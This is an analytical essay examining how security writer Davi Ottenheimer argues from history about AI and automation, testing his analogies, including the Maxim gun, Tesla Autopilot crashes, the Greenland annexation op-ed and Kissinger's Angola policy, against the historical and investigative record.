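# Davi Ottenheimer's use of history in arguments about AI and automation

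## Who Ottenheimer is and how he argues from history

Davi Ottenheimer is a computer security practitioner with a master's degree in international history. On his blog, flyingpenguin, and in conference talks, he judges current claims about artificial intelligence (AI) and automated machines by comparing them with past weapons, wars, disasters and propaganda. In these comparisons, he repeatedly complains that people sell technology on promises it cannot meet and that nobody answers for the harm when it fails.

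### Career and training

Ottenheimer studied philosophy and political science at Macalester College before taking his master's at the London School of Economics (LSE), according to *Davi Ottenheimer*, a profile by the security research firm IANS. In *CHANGEMAKERS*, an interview from the pandemic years, he recalls that he applied to the LSE for political research and that the school offered him a place to study history instead. He worked there on the ethics of military intervention. His subjects included the information warfare of Orde Wingate, a British officer, and the British invasion of Ethiopia during the Second World War, which he describes in a security engineer's terms as a case of "taking over large scale systems while not really owning them". His history adviser encouraged him to make technology his profession, and he went to work for a computer reseller in California. He dates the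 start of that career to 1994 in *16 Davi Ottenheimer, Inrupt*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet.

His later employers include Yahoo, the storage company EMC and the database company MongoDB. He also runs a consultancy, flyingpenguin LLC, and co-wrote *Securing the Virtual Environment* (2012), a book on cloud security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier then recruited him to Inrupt, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, co-founded to commercialise Solid. Solid is a set of web standards that lets people keep their data in stores they control and grant or withdraw access to it. In March 2026, Inrupt's *Press & events* page listed Ottenheimer as Vice President of Trust and Digital Ethics.

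Ottenheimer's blog, flyingpenguin, is less formal than his résumé. In January 2026 its History category carried posts on an American raid in Venezuela, a Texas university whose software flagged Plato's *Symposium* for "gender ideology", and Greenland. He writes the posts fast and mixes dates and casualty figures with insults and profanity, so readers have to separate the factual claims from the invective.

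### Data integrity and the historical record

Security courses teach three aims. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, availability means that the data is there when they need it, and integrity means that the data is accurate and has not been wrongly altered. A thief who copies a hospital record breaches confidentiality, and a crash that locks the ward out of it breaches availability. Someone who wrongly changes the blood type in the record breaches integrity, and the staff may not notice because the record still opens and looks normal.

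In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, Schneier and Ottenheimer define integrity to include completeness and quality as well as protection from tampering, "all over both time and space". They expect it to matter more than confidentiality or availability once AI agents act on people's data. They argue this partly from history. In the text on Schneier on Security (2025), they say that confidentiality became the pressing concern when the web filled with personal data, and that integrity will become the pressing concern in a web of AI agents. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they compare integrity controls with the certificates that secure web connections, which began as a luxury for banks and became something every site must have.

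*Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War*, Ottenheimer's slides for a 2018 talk on how learning models fail, matches each security aim to a kind of hostile act: espionage attacks confidentiality, sabotage attacks availability, and subversion attacks integrity. He then describes how engineers made progress on confidentiality and availability. In 2008 Microsoft warned that encrypting individual cells of a database made a basic query around 20 percent slower; by 2017 he was showing cell-level encryption as a working technique. For availability, he cites a million dollars that EMC offered in 2014 to the first customer who could show its data services switching off, and a hosting company that reached a 100 percent success rate in installing servers in January 2017. He reports no such progress for integrity, and instead shows instrument readings that may or may not be real and a report that up to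 35 percent of antimalarial drugs are useless because the supply chain's records cannot be trusted. The contrast is plausible, but a sales guarantee from EMC, one of his employers, is weak evidence that anyone had solved availability.

Ottenheimer connects security to history in the same slides. He introduces himself by saying that what excites him most about history is working out "how things really happened", which he describes as "fixing integrity in huge warehouses of data". On this view, the historical record is a data store like any other, which people corrupt by accident or on purpose and historians repair. False history is therefore a security problem, because anyone who reasons from the record is relying on bad data.

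The idea works well for dates, death tolls and signatures on treaties, but less well for causes. An engineer who suspects a file can often compare it with a trusted copy, but historians have no such copy of the events of 1903. Historians who agree on every document may still disagree about why something happened, and arguments from history usually depend on such explanations.

Ottenheimer uses two quotations to justify looking to the past. The first is the philosopher George Santayana's "Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it", which the slides date to 1906. The second is from the *KGB Lexicon* (2002) by Vasily Mitrokhin, the KGB archivist who defected to Britain. Mitrokhin calls the new "no more than a reinvention of the old" that people have entirely forgotten. His claim is bolder because it leaves no room for anything new, while Santayana warns only about people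 who forget. Neither quotation helps with the hard part of using history, which is deciding what past event a present one resembles.

Ottenheimer does not hold to Mitrokhin's line consistently either. In the *CHANGEMAKERS* interview, he explains a few companies' dominance of the web by pointing to the dot-com crash and then the mortgage crisis, and says that those conditions "may never again materialize in quite the same way". In the slides, he also gives a more modest reason for using history, which is that it is practice in generalising. He quotes the security analyst Dan Geer, who feared that specialists were replacing generalists and that people would lose sight of the big picture. Ottenheimer answers "False" and says that technology has historically helped people to generalise.

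### The form of a historical analogy

A historical analogy is an argument that a present case will go, or should be judged, like a past one because the two share a feature that mattered. Written out, it has four parts:

1. a past case with a known outcome;
2. a feature that the past case shares with the present one;
3. a claim that this feature caused the outcome;
4. a conclusion about the present case.

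Writers often leave the causal claim unstated, even though the argument depends on it. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the relations among the properties within each of them. She argued that an analogy can support a prediction only if those relations are causal. For example, if two ships share a colour and a builder, and one sinks because of a bad weld, only the shared builder is a reason to worry about the other.

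*The critical role of data hygiene in AI*, Ottenheimer's article for the technology site TechRadar, is a clear example of how he argues from history. It begins in 1847, when the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths fell sharply if doctors washed their hands. His colleagues ridiculed him, and the profession took decades to accept the finding. Ottenheimer compares the unseen germs on doctors' hands to hidden faults in data. He argues that because the germs caused deaths, the faults will spoil what AI systems produce, so companies should make data hygiene as routine as handwashing.

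The comparison with Semmelweis is reasonable as far as contamination goes. The ridicule he faced doesn't strengthen it, since colleagues also laugh at people who are wrong. Ottenheimer weakens the parallel when he says that messy data can be useful, much as compost feeds an apple tree, because dirty hands are not useful in surgery. His remedy includes data wallets built on Solid, the technology his employer sells, and the Semmelweis comparison doesn't support that step.

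Some of his comparisons are simpler. In the *CHANGEMAKERS* interview he likens the centralised web to the surveillance state of 1850s Austria, and says he finds historical events useful for explaining Google, but he predicts nothing from the resemblance. His comparison of the web to the cotton gin, in the same interview, is closer to a full argument. He says that a woman invented the gin to end slavery and it expanded slavery instead, just as the web was built to free people and came to lock up their data. He calls these "the actual facts". The gin did help slavery to spread, but Eli Whitney patented it in 1794. There is little evidence that his host, Catharine Greene, designed it, and no better evidence that it was meant to end slavery. Without the inventor's good intentions, the gin lacks the feature on which the parallel with the web depends.

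### The Greenland article

Ottenheimer's method is easiest to see in his January 2026 critique of another writer's analogies. President Trump was pressing for American control of Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. On 11 January the Washington newspaper *The Hill* ran an opinion article by John Mac Ghlionn, *The US must take Greenland, whatever the cost* (2026), the opening of which survives in AllSides' copy. Ottenheimer replied in flyingpenguin's *The Hill Publishes False History to Stoke Invasion of Greenland*, checking whether the history behind each of Mac Ghlionn's precedents was true.

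He starts with Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint British and American base. Mac Ghlionn had written that the United States built it up "through negotiation and agreement rather than force". Ottenheimer answers that between 1968 and 1973 Britain expelled every inhabitant of the Chagos Islands, more than 1,500 people, and pretended on paper that the islands had no permanent population. He adds that the International Court of Justice ruled British administration illegal in 2019.

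The legal record supports him and is more interesting than his summary. As Chatham House's *If Trump's 'framework' Greenland agreement relies on creating 'sovereign' bases* (2026) explains, Britain detached the islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, with the agreement of a Mauritian delegation. The court found that this consent was invalid because the delegation was still under British influence. Its opinion was advisory, though Britain chose to follow it. In 2024 the British government agreed to hand over sovereignty in return for keeping the base, and according to Chatham House's *Trump, Diego Garcia and the 'Donroe Doctrine' in the Indian Ocean* (2026), the exclusion of the Chagossians from those talks has drawn complaints. The invalid agreement damages Mac Ghlionn's precedent more than a flat denial that any agreement existed would.

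Ottenheimer's correction about Iceland partly fails. He points out that Britain invaded the neutral country on 10 May 1940 and that American troops took over in July 1941, eventually numbering 40,000 in a country of 120,000 people. He mocks Mac Ghlionn for calling this diplomacy. But Mac Ghlionn comes close to admitting the point in the sentence Ottenheimer quotes, writing that the island "mattered more than diplomatic niceties". Ottenheimer also leaves out that Iceland's government agreed to the American arrival, under British pressure and with British soldiers already ashore.

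Mac Ghlionn had apparently classed Okinawa as a case of negotiation in the face of local resistance. Ottenheimer replies by citing the battle of 1945 and the American administration that lasted until 1972. By his figures, more than 12,000 Americans and 82,000 Japanese troops died in the battle, along with 40,000 to 150,000 Okinawan civilians. The United States took the island by force, though "negotiation" could describe how it stayed, since a treaty with Japan covers the bases today.

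The dispute then moves from facts to the causes of the Alaska purchase. Mac Ghlionn wrote that America bought the territory "to keep Russia away from its doorstep". Ottenheimer objects that Russia proposed the sale because it was short of money after the Crimean War and feared losing Alaska to Britain in another war. He exaggerates when he adds that America hardly wanted Alaska, since the Senate approved the treaty by 37 votes to 2. Still, he is right that Russia wanted to sell, which is an important difference from Greenland, which Denmark does not want to sell.

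In the last of the five cases, Panama, Ottenheimer objects to what Mac Ghlionn left out. Mac Ghlionn did say that the United States backed Panama's break from Colombia. Ottenheimer adds that Colombia's senate rejected the canal treaty in August 1903 and that Theodore Roosevelt sent warships. Panama declared independence on 3 November, and fifteen days later a French lobbyist with money in the canal company signed the new treaty on its behalf. Roosevelt said afterwards, "I took the Canal Zone and let Congress debate". These details don't make Mac Ghlionn's statement untrue, but they make Panama a poor example of negotiation.

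After finding the history bad, Ottenheimer applies a second test, which is whether the conclusion depends on that history. He calls the precedents "load-bearing lies" and says that without them only a bare demand for annexation remains. This claims too much, because Mac Ghlionn opens with an argument from location, melting ice and rival powers ("Geography still governs fate"), and that argument, whether or not it is sound, does not need Okinawa. The precedents served to reassure readers that America has done this sort of thing before by decent means, and Ottenheimer's corrections do destroy that reassurance. They are less effective against a reader who cares only whether the United States can take and keep strategic ground. That reader may find the corrected history, with its warships and expulsions, a better precedent than the false one.

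Calling the errors "lies" is a claim about intent, which the errors alone do not prove. Five bad precedents also do not rule out a good one. Just Security, a law and policy site, considers the most direct comparison to be the US Virgin Islands, which Denmark sold to the United States in 1917 for $25 million. The United States wanted to protect the approach to the Panama Canal and keep Germany out of the Caribbean, much as Trump now talks about shipping lanes, Russia and China. Ottenheimer does not discuss this sale. He ends with his own analogy, to Nazi *Lebensraum*, and treats it less carefully than he demanded of Mac Ghlionn. *Lebensraum* was a programme to clear eastern Europe of its peoples and settle Germans there, and nothing he quotes from the article proposes that for Greenland.

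Ottenheimer tests historical analogies by asking whether the history is accurate and whether the argument depends on it, though he never sets these tests out as a method. An analogy can pass both and still fail if the feature the two cases share did not cause the outcome. Ottenheimer comes close to testing for cause when he discusses Alaska, but he doesn't pursue it. His own comparisons need this test at least as much as Mac Ghlionn's, since a writer who thinks of history as data repair will be more reliable on facts than on causes.

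The test of cause weakens the Greenland article more than the fact-checking does. The places the article compares all have strategic value, but other factors decided what happened to them. In Alaska it was Russia's wish to sell, in Okinawa Japan's defeat, and in the Chagos Islands Britain's power over a colony. Greenland belongs to an ally that is neither at war with the United States nor willing to sell. The choice of feature is also open to dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Greenland Matters* offers the Panama Canal Zone as a possible model for a settlement. It looks at the terms on which Panama let the Americans run the canal, while Ottenheimer looks at how the Americans got those terms. In Greenland itself, the United States has kept forces for decades without owning the island, under a defence agreement that Denmark signed in 1951.

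## Responsibility for automated machines: the Maxim gun and Tesla's Autopilot

On 3 August 2016, three months after a driver died in a Tesla that was steering itself, Ottenheimer gave a keynote at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. He called it *Great Disasters of Machine Learning* (2016). Machine learning is software that works out its rules from examples instead of taking them from a programmer, and Ottenheimer argued that somebody has to answer for what it does. His slides are mostly pictures and slogans, but they add up to an argument:

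1. People readily believe that machines will do things better than they can.
2. Machine learning is now so cheap and simple that anyone can use it, including people who do not understand it.
3. Machines built this way repeat old human mistakes, only faster.
4. So a named owner must answer for the result.

One of Ottenheimer's examples of misplaced belief is SegNet, a Cambridge program that labels the parts of a road scene. Its makers said it labelled more than 90 percent of pixels correctly. Ottenheimer showed its output for a road outside Britain (apparently in Botswana, judging by an independence date he gave in a later talk) and called the result a disaster. The percentage is a poor guide to safety in any case, because a pedestrian fills very few pixels.

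In flyingpenguin's *2016 BSidesLV Ground Truth Keynote* (2016), a summary of his talk, Ottenheimer says machines with a narrow focus "repeat avoidable disasters". Amazon's same-day delivery is a fair example. The company said it did not look at race when it drew its delivery maps, yet the maps followed old racial divisions. The examples support the word "repeat" better than "faster", since none of them measures speed.

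The argument is also missing the premise that whoever controls a machine and profits from it should answer for it, because the machine cannot. Without that premise, the argument gives everyone a reason to be careful but doesn't settle who is responsible when things go wrong. Ottenheimer comes closest to stating it when he mocks Uber, whose pricing software charged $100 fares during a hostage siege in Sydney: "blame our algorithm. no person in charge here".

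### The Maxim gun

Ottenheimer's historical case is the Maxim gun. Earlier rapid-fire guns such as the Gatling needed a soldier to turn a crank. Hiram Maxim, an American inventor working in London, used each shot's recoil to eject the spent cartridge and load the next, so the gun kept firing as long as someone held the trigger. On his slide, Ottenheimer calls Maxim "an egomaniacal draft dodger" who patented the first true automatic weapon in 1883. He says the British used it in colonial Africa, the Germans used it in the First World War "to turn earth into hell", and Maxim "died proud". Ottenheimer credits the passage to C. J. Chivers, whose book *The Gun* (2010) is mainly about the Kalashnikov rifle.

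Leaving the insults aside, most of Ottenheimer's account is right. Maxim had a working gun by 1884. British forces took Maxims to Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, where they and their Egyptian troops killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50, although artillery and rifles did much of the killing. The way Ottenheimer divides up the gun's users is misleading, because Britain's Vickers gun of the First World War was an improved Maxim and Germany had used Maxims in its own African colonies.

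The history of the machine gun fits poorly with his claim that people readily believe in machines, because some European officers trusted the gun too little. In *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), the historian John Ellis described officers who used it freely against Africans but doubted that it would matter much in a war between Europeans. British infantry battalions went to war in 1914 with two machine guns each.

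A bigger difficulty is that the Maxim gun worked, killing the people its users aimed it at, whereas Autopilot failed to protect its own user. The comparison therefore can't rest on lethality. In both cases, a machine took over a task that had needed constant human effort, which multiplied what one person could do. That helps to explain Omdurman, but not a crash in which one man in one car stopped watching the road. The gun is better suited to a warning about scale, and Ottenheimer used it that way later in 2016. In *Pwning Machine Learning (ML) for Fun and Profit*, he put the same slide after a heading on the "inevitable militarization" of technology.

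The gun is also a weak precedent for holding makers responsible. Nobody held Maxim responsible for how it was used, and Britain knighted him. He had no control over a gun once he had sold it, so the blame falls more naturally on the governments that used it. Tesla can change the software in its cars after it sells them, which is a better reason to hold the company responsible than the comparison with Maxim.

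In *Breaking Bad AI*, a 2020 talk, Ottenheimer used a closer parallel to Tesla's case, the 1905 boiler explosion that killed 58 people at the Grover shoe factory in Massachusetts. In both cases, a product failed people who were relying on it. Within two years of the explosion, the state passed strict safety laws despite manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference".

### The death of Joshua Brown

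Joshua Brown, a former Navy bomb-disposal technician, filmed his Tesla driving itself. In April 2016 he described how the car had avoided a truck that merged into his lane. He said "I actually wasn't watching" and blamed the other driver. Ottenheimer commented at the time that a human would have spotted the danger far earlier than the car did.

On 7 May, Brown was travelling east on a highway near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. Autopilot was controlling his speed and keeping him in his lane. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Brown had used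 Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and that it had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

Ottenheimer explains this by what he calls an expectation gap, the difference between what users believe an automated system has learned to do and what it can do. In his account, Brown expected the car to avoid collisions, but it had learned something much narrower. Ottenheimer blames aggressive marketing and "beta" software that Tesla sent to its cars without making clear how it worked. He says the two together left no safety margin "even for experts".

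Few drivers who read the words "collision avoidance" would have guessed how limited Tesla's emergency braking was. In *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explained that the car's camera recognised vehicles using a large set of pictures of their backs, which did not include the side of a trailer as a target. The emergency brakes also engaged only when the camera and radar agreed, and Tesla had designed both to prevent rear-end collisions. During its inquiry, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their cars up to the 2016 model year, and none had designed its brakes to respond to crossing traffic.

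The evidence that Brown himself misunderstood the car is indirect. The NTSB inferred the misunderstanding from how he used Autopilot and could not establish why he wasn't watching the road. Ottenheimer later said the car "chose to kill", which is wrong because investigators found no record that it had detected anything in its path.

Ottenheimer bases his argument that an attentive driver would have survived on having 11 seconds of clear road. He gets this figure by dividing 1,000 feet by 95 feet per second and rounding up from 10.5. But 95 feet per second is 65 mph, the speed limit, and he reports on the same slide that the car was traveling at 74 mph. At that speed, about 108.5 feet per second, it would have covered the distance in 9.2 seconds.

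His point holds despite the mistake. He cites a test in which a Tesla stopped from 60 mph in 108 feet. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so from 74 mph the car would need about 164 feet. If the driver took a second and a half to react, the car would travel another 163 feet before braking. The total is about 330 feet, a third of the distance available.

The NTSB calculated a longer line of sight, 1,132 feet, which gives up to 10.4 seconds at 74 mph, close to Ottenheimer's answer. NHTSA's reconstruction gave at least seven seconds. Brown would have needed some of that time to see that the truck was turning, because a witness saw the Tesla come over the rise before the turn began. Even so, the NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

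### How the investigators divided the blame

In his slides, Ottenheimer treats the truck driver only as a witness. The NTSB put the truck driver's failure to yield first in its statement of probable cause, together with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let Brown disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The NTSB determines cause but does not assign fault or legal liability.

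NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It called distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable" and said that manufacturers must design for inattentive drivers, but it accepted that Tesla had dealt with the risk. It treated the name "Autopilot" as outside its inquiry. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, discussed the name in a statement that the board's chairman joined. He wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial job when the autopilot is on, while ordinary drivers may conclude that they can stop paying attention.

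Hart also argued from history. He wrote that the aviation industry in its early days often introduced automation "because we can", and learned from experience to design for the pilot and the machine together. His analogy is stronger than the Maxim gun analogy because in both the cockpit and the car, a person has to supervise a machine that does most of the work.

Ottenheimer had therefore identified the design problem a year before the NTSB reported, though he also listed marketing as a cause and the board did not. He was also right to distrust Tesla's figure of one death in 130 million miles on Autopilot. At the national rate he quotes, 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving over that distance would produce 1.4 deaths, so a single death is almost no evidence of whether Autopilot is safer. NHTSA reported that crashes that set off airbags fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla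 installed Autosteer, its steering software, but that figure covers all driving in those cars, whether or not Autopilot was on.

The best evidence that such machines repeat errors came after the keynote, in 2019, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. This time the NTSB added two contributing factors: Tesla had not limited the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA had not developed a way to check manufacturers' safeguards. The board had recommended both steps after Brown's death.

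### Court and regulatory decisions in 2025 and 2026

The main court decision concerns another crash in 2019, in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove his Tesla through an intersection at about 62 mph with Autopilot on. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to the investor site Parameter. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

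Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that references to chief executive Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury had heard about both Musk's promises and the car's design, the two sides of Ottenheimer's expectation gap.

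The verdict may not survive Tesla's appeal, which was pending in July 2026 when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting the company. According to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. NHTSA made a similar comparison in 2017, when it judged Tesla's brakes against the state of the art. If the appeals court agrees with the Chamber, no single company may be held responsible for an expectation gap that the whole industry shares.

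Regulators have also become stricter. After a later NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention warnings. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla misled buyers with the name "Autopilot", and threatened to suspend the company's sales in the state. Tesla avoided the suspension, according to a notice in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

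### Ottenheimer's remedies

One of the three remedies Ottenheimer proposed in 2016 is "reflective (due) process", which he traces to the philosopher John Locke. Under it, the people behind a system should accept criticism of it, question the values built into it, look for bias and admit where it may fall short. This is a good attitude, but outsiders need evidence to hold anyone to it. The NTSB found that only Tesla could retrieve the data from Brown's car, so nobody else could check the record's integrity without the company's help.

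Ottenheimer also asks for "augmentation not authorimation", where "authorimation" is his pun for automation that takes over a person's authority. His example is a driver asleep at the wheel of a car on Autopilot. But Tesla's instructions already made Autopilot a form of augmentation, since they told drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. People are poor at monitoring automation, as the NTSB noted, and a warning in a manual doesn't change that. His remedy makes more sense if the person keeps driving and the machine monitors for errors, as emergency braking does.

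The last remedy is to hold accountable the "algowner", Ottenheimer's word for the person or company that owns an algorithm and should answer for its results. An algowner must keep the tool under proper control and use it only in appropriate circumstances. The NTSB's recommendation that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions is a practical version of this rule.

"Owner" could mean either Brown, who owned the car, or Tesla, which controlled the software. Tesla is the better candidate where the fault lies in the design, because only Tesla could change it. But the Key Largo jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, with good reason. Naming a single owner makes it easy to know whom to ask, but it is too simple a way to divide the blame.

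### Texas A&M and Plato

Texas A&M University told Martin Peterson, a philosophy professor, to drop readings from Plato's *Symposium*. In *Texas culture war robot just killed Plato*, published on flyingpenguin in January 2026, Ottenheimer says that the university's "censorship AI" flagged the dialogue and that administrators "wouldn't overrule their own robot".

The university system did have software of this kind. The Texas Tribune (2025) obtained emails about an AI tool that staff were using to search syllabi and course descriptions for words that might conflict with new rules on teaching race and gender. When an official asked it how many courses at one campus discussed feminism, the number changed each time she reworded the question. A spokesman said decisions would be made "by people, not software". In January a vice chancellor confirmed that the university system had used AI to screen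 courses, according to WTAW's *Update From The Texas A&M System And The A&M President* (2026).

News reports of the Plato decision, however, describe people making it. Peterson submitted his syllabus in December and pointed out its module on race and gender ideology. His department head replied, "The College leadership team and I have discussed your syllabus", in an email quoted in the Star-Telegram's *Texas A&M tells professor to cut Plato*. She told him to remove the modules on race and gender, along with the Plato readings, or teach a different course. The university told The Texas Tribune that it had approved other sections of the course that included Plato but not those modules. Software may have picked out Peterson's syllabus earlier, but none of these reports says that it did, or that officials felt bound by its answer.

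Ottenheimer's version of the story conflicts with his own principle. The regents wrote the policy, and the department head and college leaders applied it. Describing them as obeying a robot offers them the same excuse he mocked when Uber used it. The professors who challenged the policy in August 2026 avoided that mistake by suing the regents (Priest, 2026, *Texas A&M sued over teaching limits on race, gender*).

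## Ignored warnings: Angola, Pearl Harbor and the Hindenburg

Ottenheimer's 2016 keynote was mostly about people who trusted machines too much. On 25 July 2017, he returned to the same Las Vegas conference with *Hidden Hot Battle Lessons of Cold War*, a talk about people who had good information and refused to use it. He gave the talk again at a 2018 conference in Santa Clara. In the slides from that version, he argues that a statesman and a computer program can fail to learn in much the same way.

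### Kissinger as a closed learning model

Ottenheimer's main example is Angola in 1975. Portugal was giving up the colony, and three armed movements wanted to replace it. The MPLA was Marxist and had Soviet and Cuban help, while its rivals, the FNLA and UNITA, presented themselves as anti-communist. Ottenheimer tells the story in these steps:

1. American diplomats who knew the region saw a local contest for power, with no real threat to the security of the United States.
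2. Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, dismissed them as "bleeding hearts".
3. He wanted to give the Soviet Union a quagmire like Vietnam. Winning would cost about $100 million, which was too much to hide, so he chose $14 million of long-term subversion that the American public would not see.
4. A civil war followed that lasted 27 years and killed 500,000 people.

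Ottenheimer calls Kissinger's thinking a "Closed Learning Model (Cognitively Blind)", his term for a decision-maker, human or machine, that shuts out evidence against its assumptions. He then turns to computers under the heading "Don't Repeat Past Mistake", with examples including an altered speed-limit sign and a Twitter campaign against the broadcaster Al Jazeera that was "71% bots". A system that learns from such material without checking it will reach wrong conclusions with as much confidence as Kissinger did.

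Ottenheimer's account of ignored experts is largely right. His slides cite a master's thesis, Dowdall's *The Birth and Death of a Tar Baby* (2009), which reports that Kissinger went through three assistant secretaries for Africa between 1974 and 1976. One of them, Nathaniel Davis, led a task force that mostly favoured diplomacy in Angola. He warned that secret aid would leak and that the Soviets could increase their aid more easily. Kissinger went ahead with the aid, and Davis left. The CIA suspected the American consul in Angola of leftist bias and told its new station chief to be careful about sharing information with him. The station chief had never worked in Africa. "My mind was not clouded by many facts", he recalled in an account held by the National Security Archive.

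Kissinger looks less closed-minded in Robb's *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year* (2024), which draws on newly declassified records. The defence secretary, the head of the CIA and two of Kissinger's close advisers all objected, and he argued with them. One adviser, Joseph Sisco, told him that Angola was "simply not important enough". Kissinger replied that if America did nothing so soon after its defeat in Vietnam, other countries would decide it had lost its will. The talking points for his meeting of 27 June, in the National Security Council's *Talking Points for Secretary Kissinger* (1975), even describe American interests in Angola as "important but by no means vital".

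Kissinger accepted much of what the experts said about Angola but disagreed with them about the purpose of the decision, because he cared about America's reputation and they cared about the region. The equivalent in machine learning is a bad objective, where engineers have set the system to maximise the wrong thing. Better data does not fix this, and Ottenheimer's talk is almost entirely about data.

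Listening to every dissenter would not have solved the problem either. William Hyland, the other adviser, thought American aid was unnecessary because President Mobutu of neighbouring Zaire would never let the MPLA take power, but the MPLA took power that November.

Dowdall's thesis contains a better example of a closed model, and it starts earlier. From about 1970, American policymakers assumed that white and colonial governments in southern Africa would last. They therefore discouraged diplomats from meeting most of the rebel leaders, and so learned little about the rebels that might have challenged the assumption. The April 1974 coup in Lisbon, which ended Portugal's will to keep its colonies, took Washington by surprise.

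Engineers call this problem a feedback loop. If police software sends patrols to the districts with the most past arrests, the patrols make more arrests there, and the new figures seem to prove the software right. Even if every record is accurate, the system never collects the evidence that would correct it. Ottenheimer's slides put the earlier policy and the 1975 decision under one heading, which hides his best parallel.

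### How much of the war was American policy

The $14 million was only the first part of the funding. President Ford approved $6 million in July 1975, and on Dowdall's dates another $8 million and $10.7 million followed by 20 August. These figures make more sense as separate payments than as the rising total Dowdall presents. The first two add up to Ottenheimer's $14 million, and all three come to $24.7 million, which matches the $25 million that Robb gives for August. The final total was $31.7 million, according to Time's *Our War in Angola*, a report on the memoir of John Stockwell, who ran the operation for the CIA.

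Ottenheimer's idea that Kissinger wanted a war without a winner also fits only the start of US involvement in Angola. Stockwell says the CIA at first meant only to slow the MPLA but soon wanted to win. The historian Piero Gleijeses thinks Kissinger hoped to install a friendly government and regain some prestige with little effort (*Henry Kissinger's Angola*, Africa Is a Country, 2023). If so, Kissinger was reckless but wasn't planning a quagmire.

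Historians disagree about how far the United States caused the war. Gleijeses dates the fighting from the spring of 1975 and the first American and South African weapons from July, which suggests that the Angolans began it. The three movements had already fought one another for years. But Schmidt points out in *How the US Sabotaged Angola's Independence, 1975* that the CIA renewed its secret support for the FNLA in January, within a week of a peace agreement, and that the FNLA was attacking MPLA activists by March. Schmidt calls American intervention "one of the major factors" in Angola's ruin.

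The months after July are easier to judge. South Africa invaded in October with American encouragement, Cuba sent troops to stop the invasion, and Cuban soldiers stayed until 1991. American policy made the war bigger and probably longer, but it can't account for all 27 years, because Congress banned covert aid in 1976 and didn't restore military aid to UNITA until 1986. Ottenheimer's death toll, at least, is not inflated, since Schmidt's estimate is about one million, twice his figure.

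Newspapers exposed the operation, and Congress cut off the money within months. Nobody persuaded Kissinger, but Congress was an outside body with the power to stop him. The ban therefore supports Ottenheimer's demand for accountability better than it supports his demand for clean data.

### Mozambique and Cuito Cuanavale

Ottenheimer's slide on Mozambique lists "27 Years of Mozambique Civil War (1964-1992)" and one million dead. Those dates span 28 years and wrongly combine two wars. The war of independence against Portugal began in 1964 and ended with the Portuguese coup. The civil war began around 1977, between the new government and rebels supported by Rhodesia and later South Africa. The estimate of a million dead is for the civil war.

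The mistake matters because the slide comes straight after Kissinger's choice on Angola, which makes Mozambique look like another result of that choice. Kissinger treated the two countries differently, which shows that he did not apply one fixed idea to everything. As Robb notes, Kissinger recognised Mozambique's Marxist government because he believed that Moscow had less influence over it than over the MPLA.

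The "hot battle" of the talk's title took place at Cuito Cuanavale, a town in southern Angola, in 1987 and 1988. Ottenheimer says that South Africa failed there and had to withdraw, and that the "Angolan-Cuban win liberated blacks". Nelson Mandela agreed, calling it a "decisive defeat of the racist army" in a speech quoted in The Conversation's *It's 30 years since Cuito Cuanavale*. But Magnus Malan, South Africa's defence minister at the time, claimed a great victory in his memoirs, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Cuito Cuanavale revisited* (2007).

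Each side can defend its claim because the two had different aims. The South African military says it wanted to keep the town of Mavinga out of enemy hands to protect UNITA's base at Jamba. South African History Online's *Battle of Cuito Cuanavale 1988* records that it managed this, but it did not drive the Angolans and Cubans out of Cuito Cuanavale. The military historians David Katz and Evert Kleynhans call the result a "grey area" in Business Day's *Finding the roots of the Battle of Cuito Cuanavale* (2023). The most reasonable reading is that the fighting ended in a stalemate but had large political results, including Namibia's independence and the departure of the South African and Cuban armies from Angola. Ottenheimer is more accurate about those results than about the fighting.

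Ottenheimer's argument about learning doesn't depend on the battle, because Davis's warnings had already come true by early 1976, when the secret was out and the MPLA controlled the capital and the north. By Ottenheimer's own dates, the civil war continued until 2002, so the battle was not the "End Point" his slide calls it.

### Two uses of Pearl Harbor

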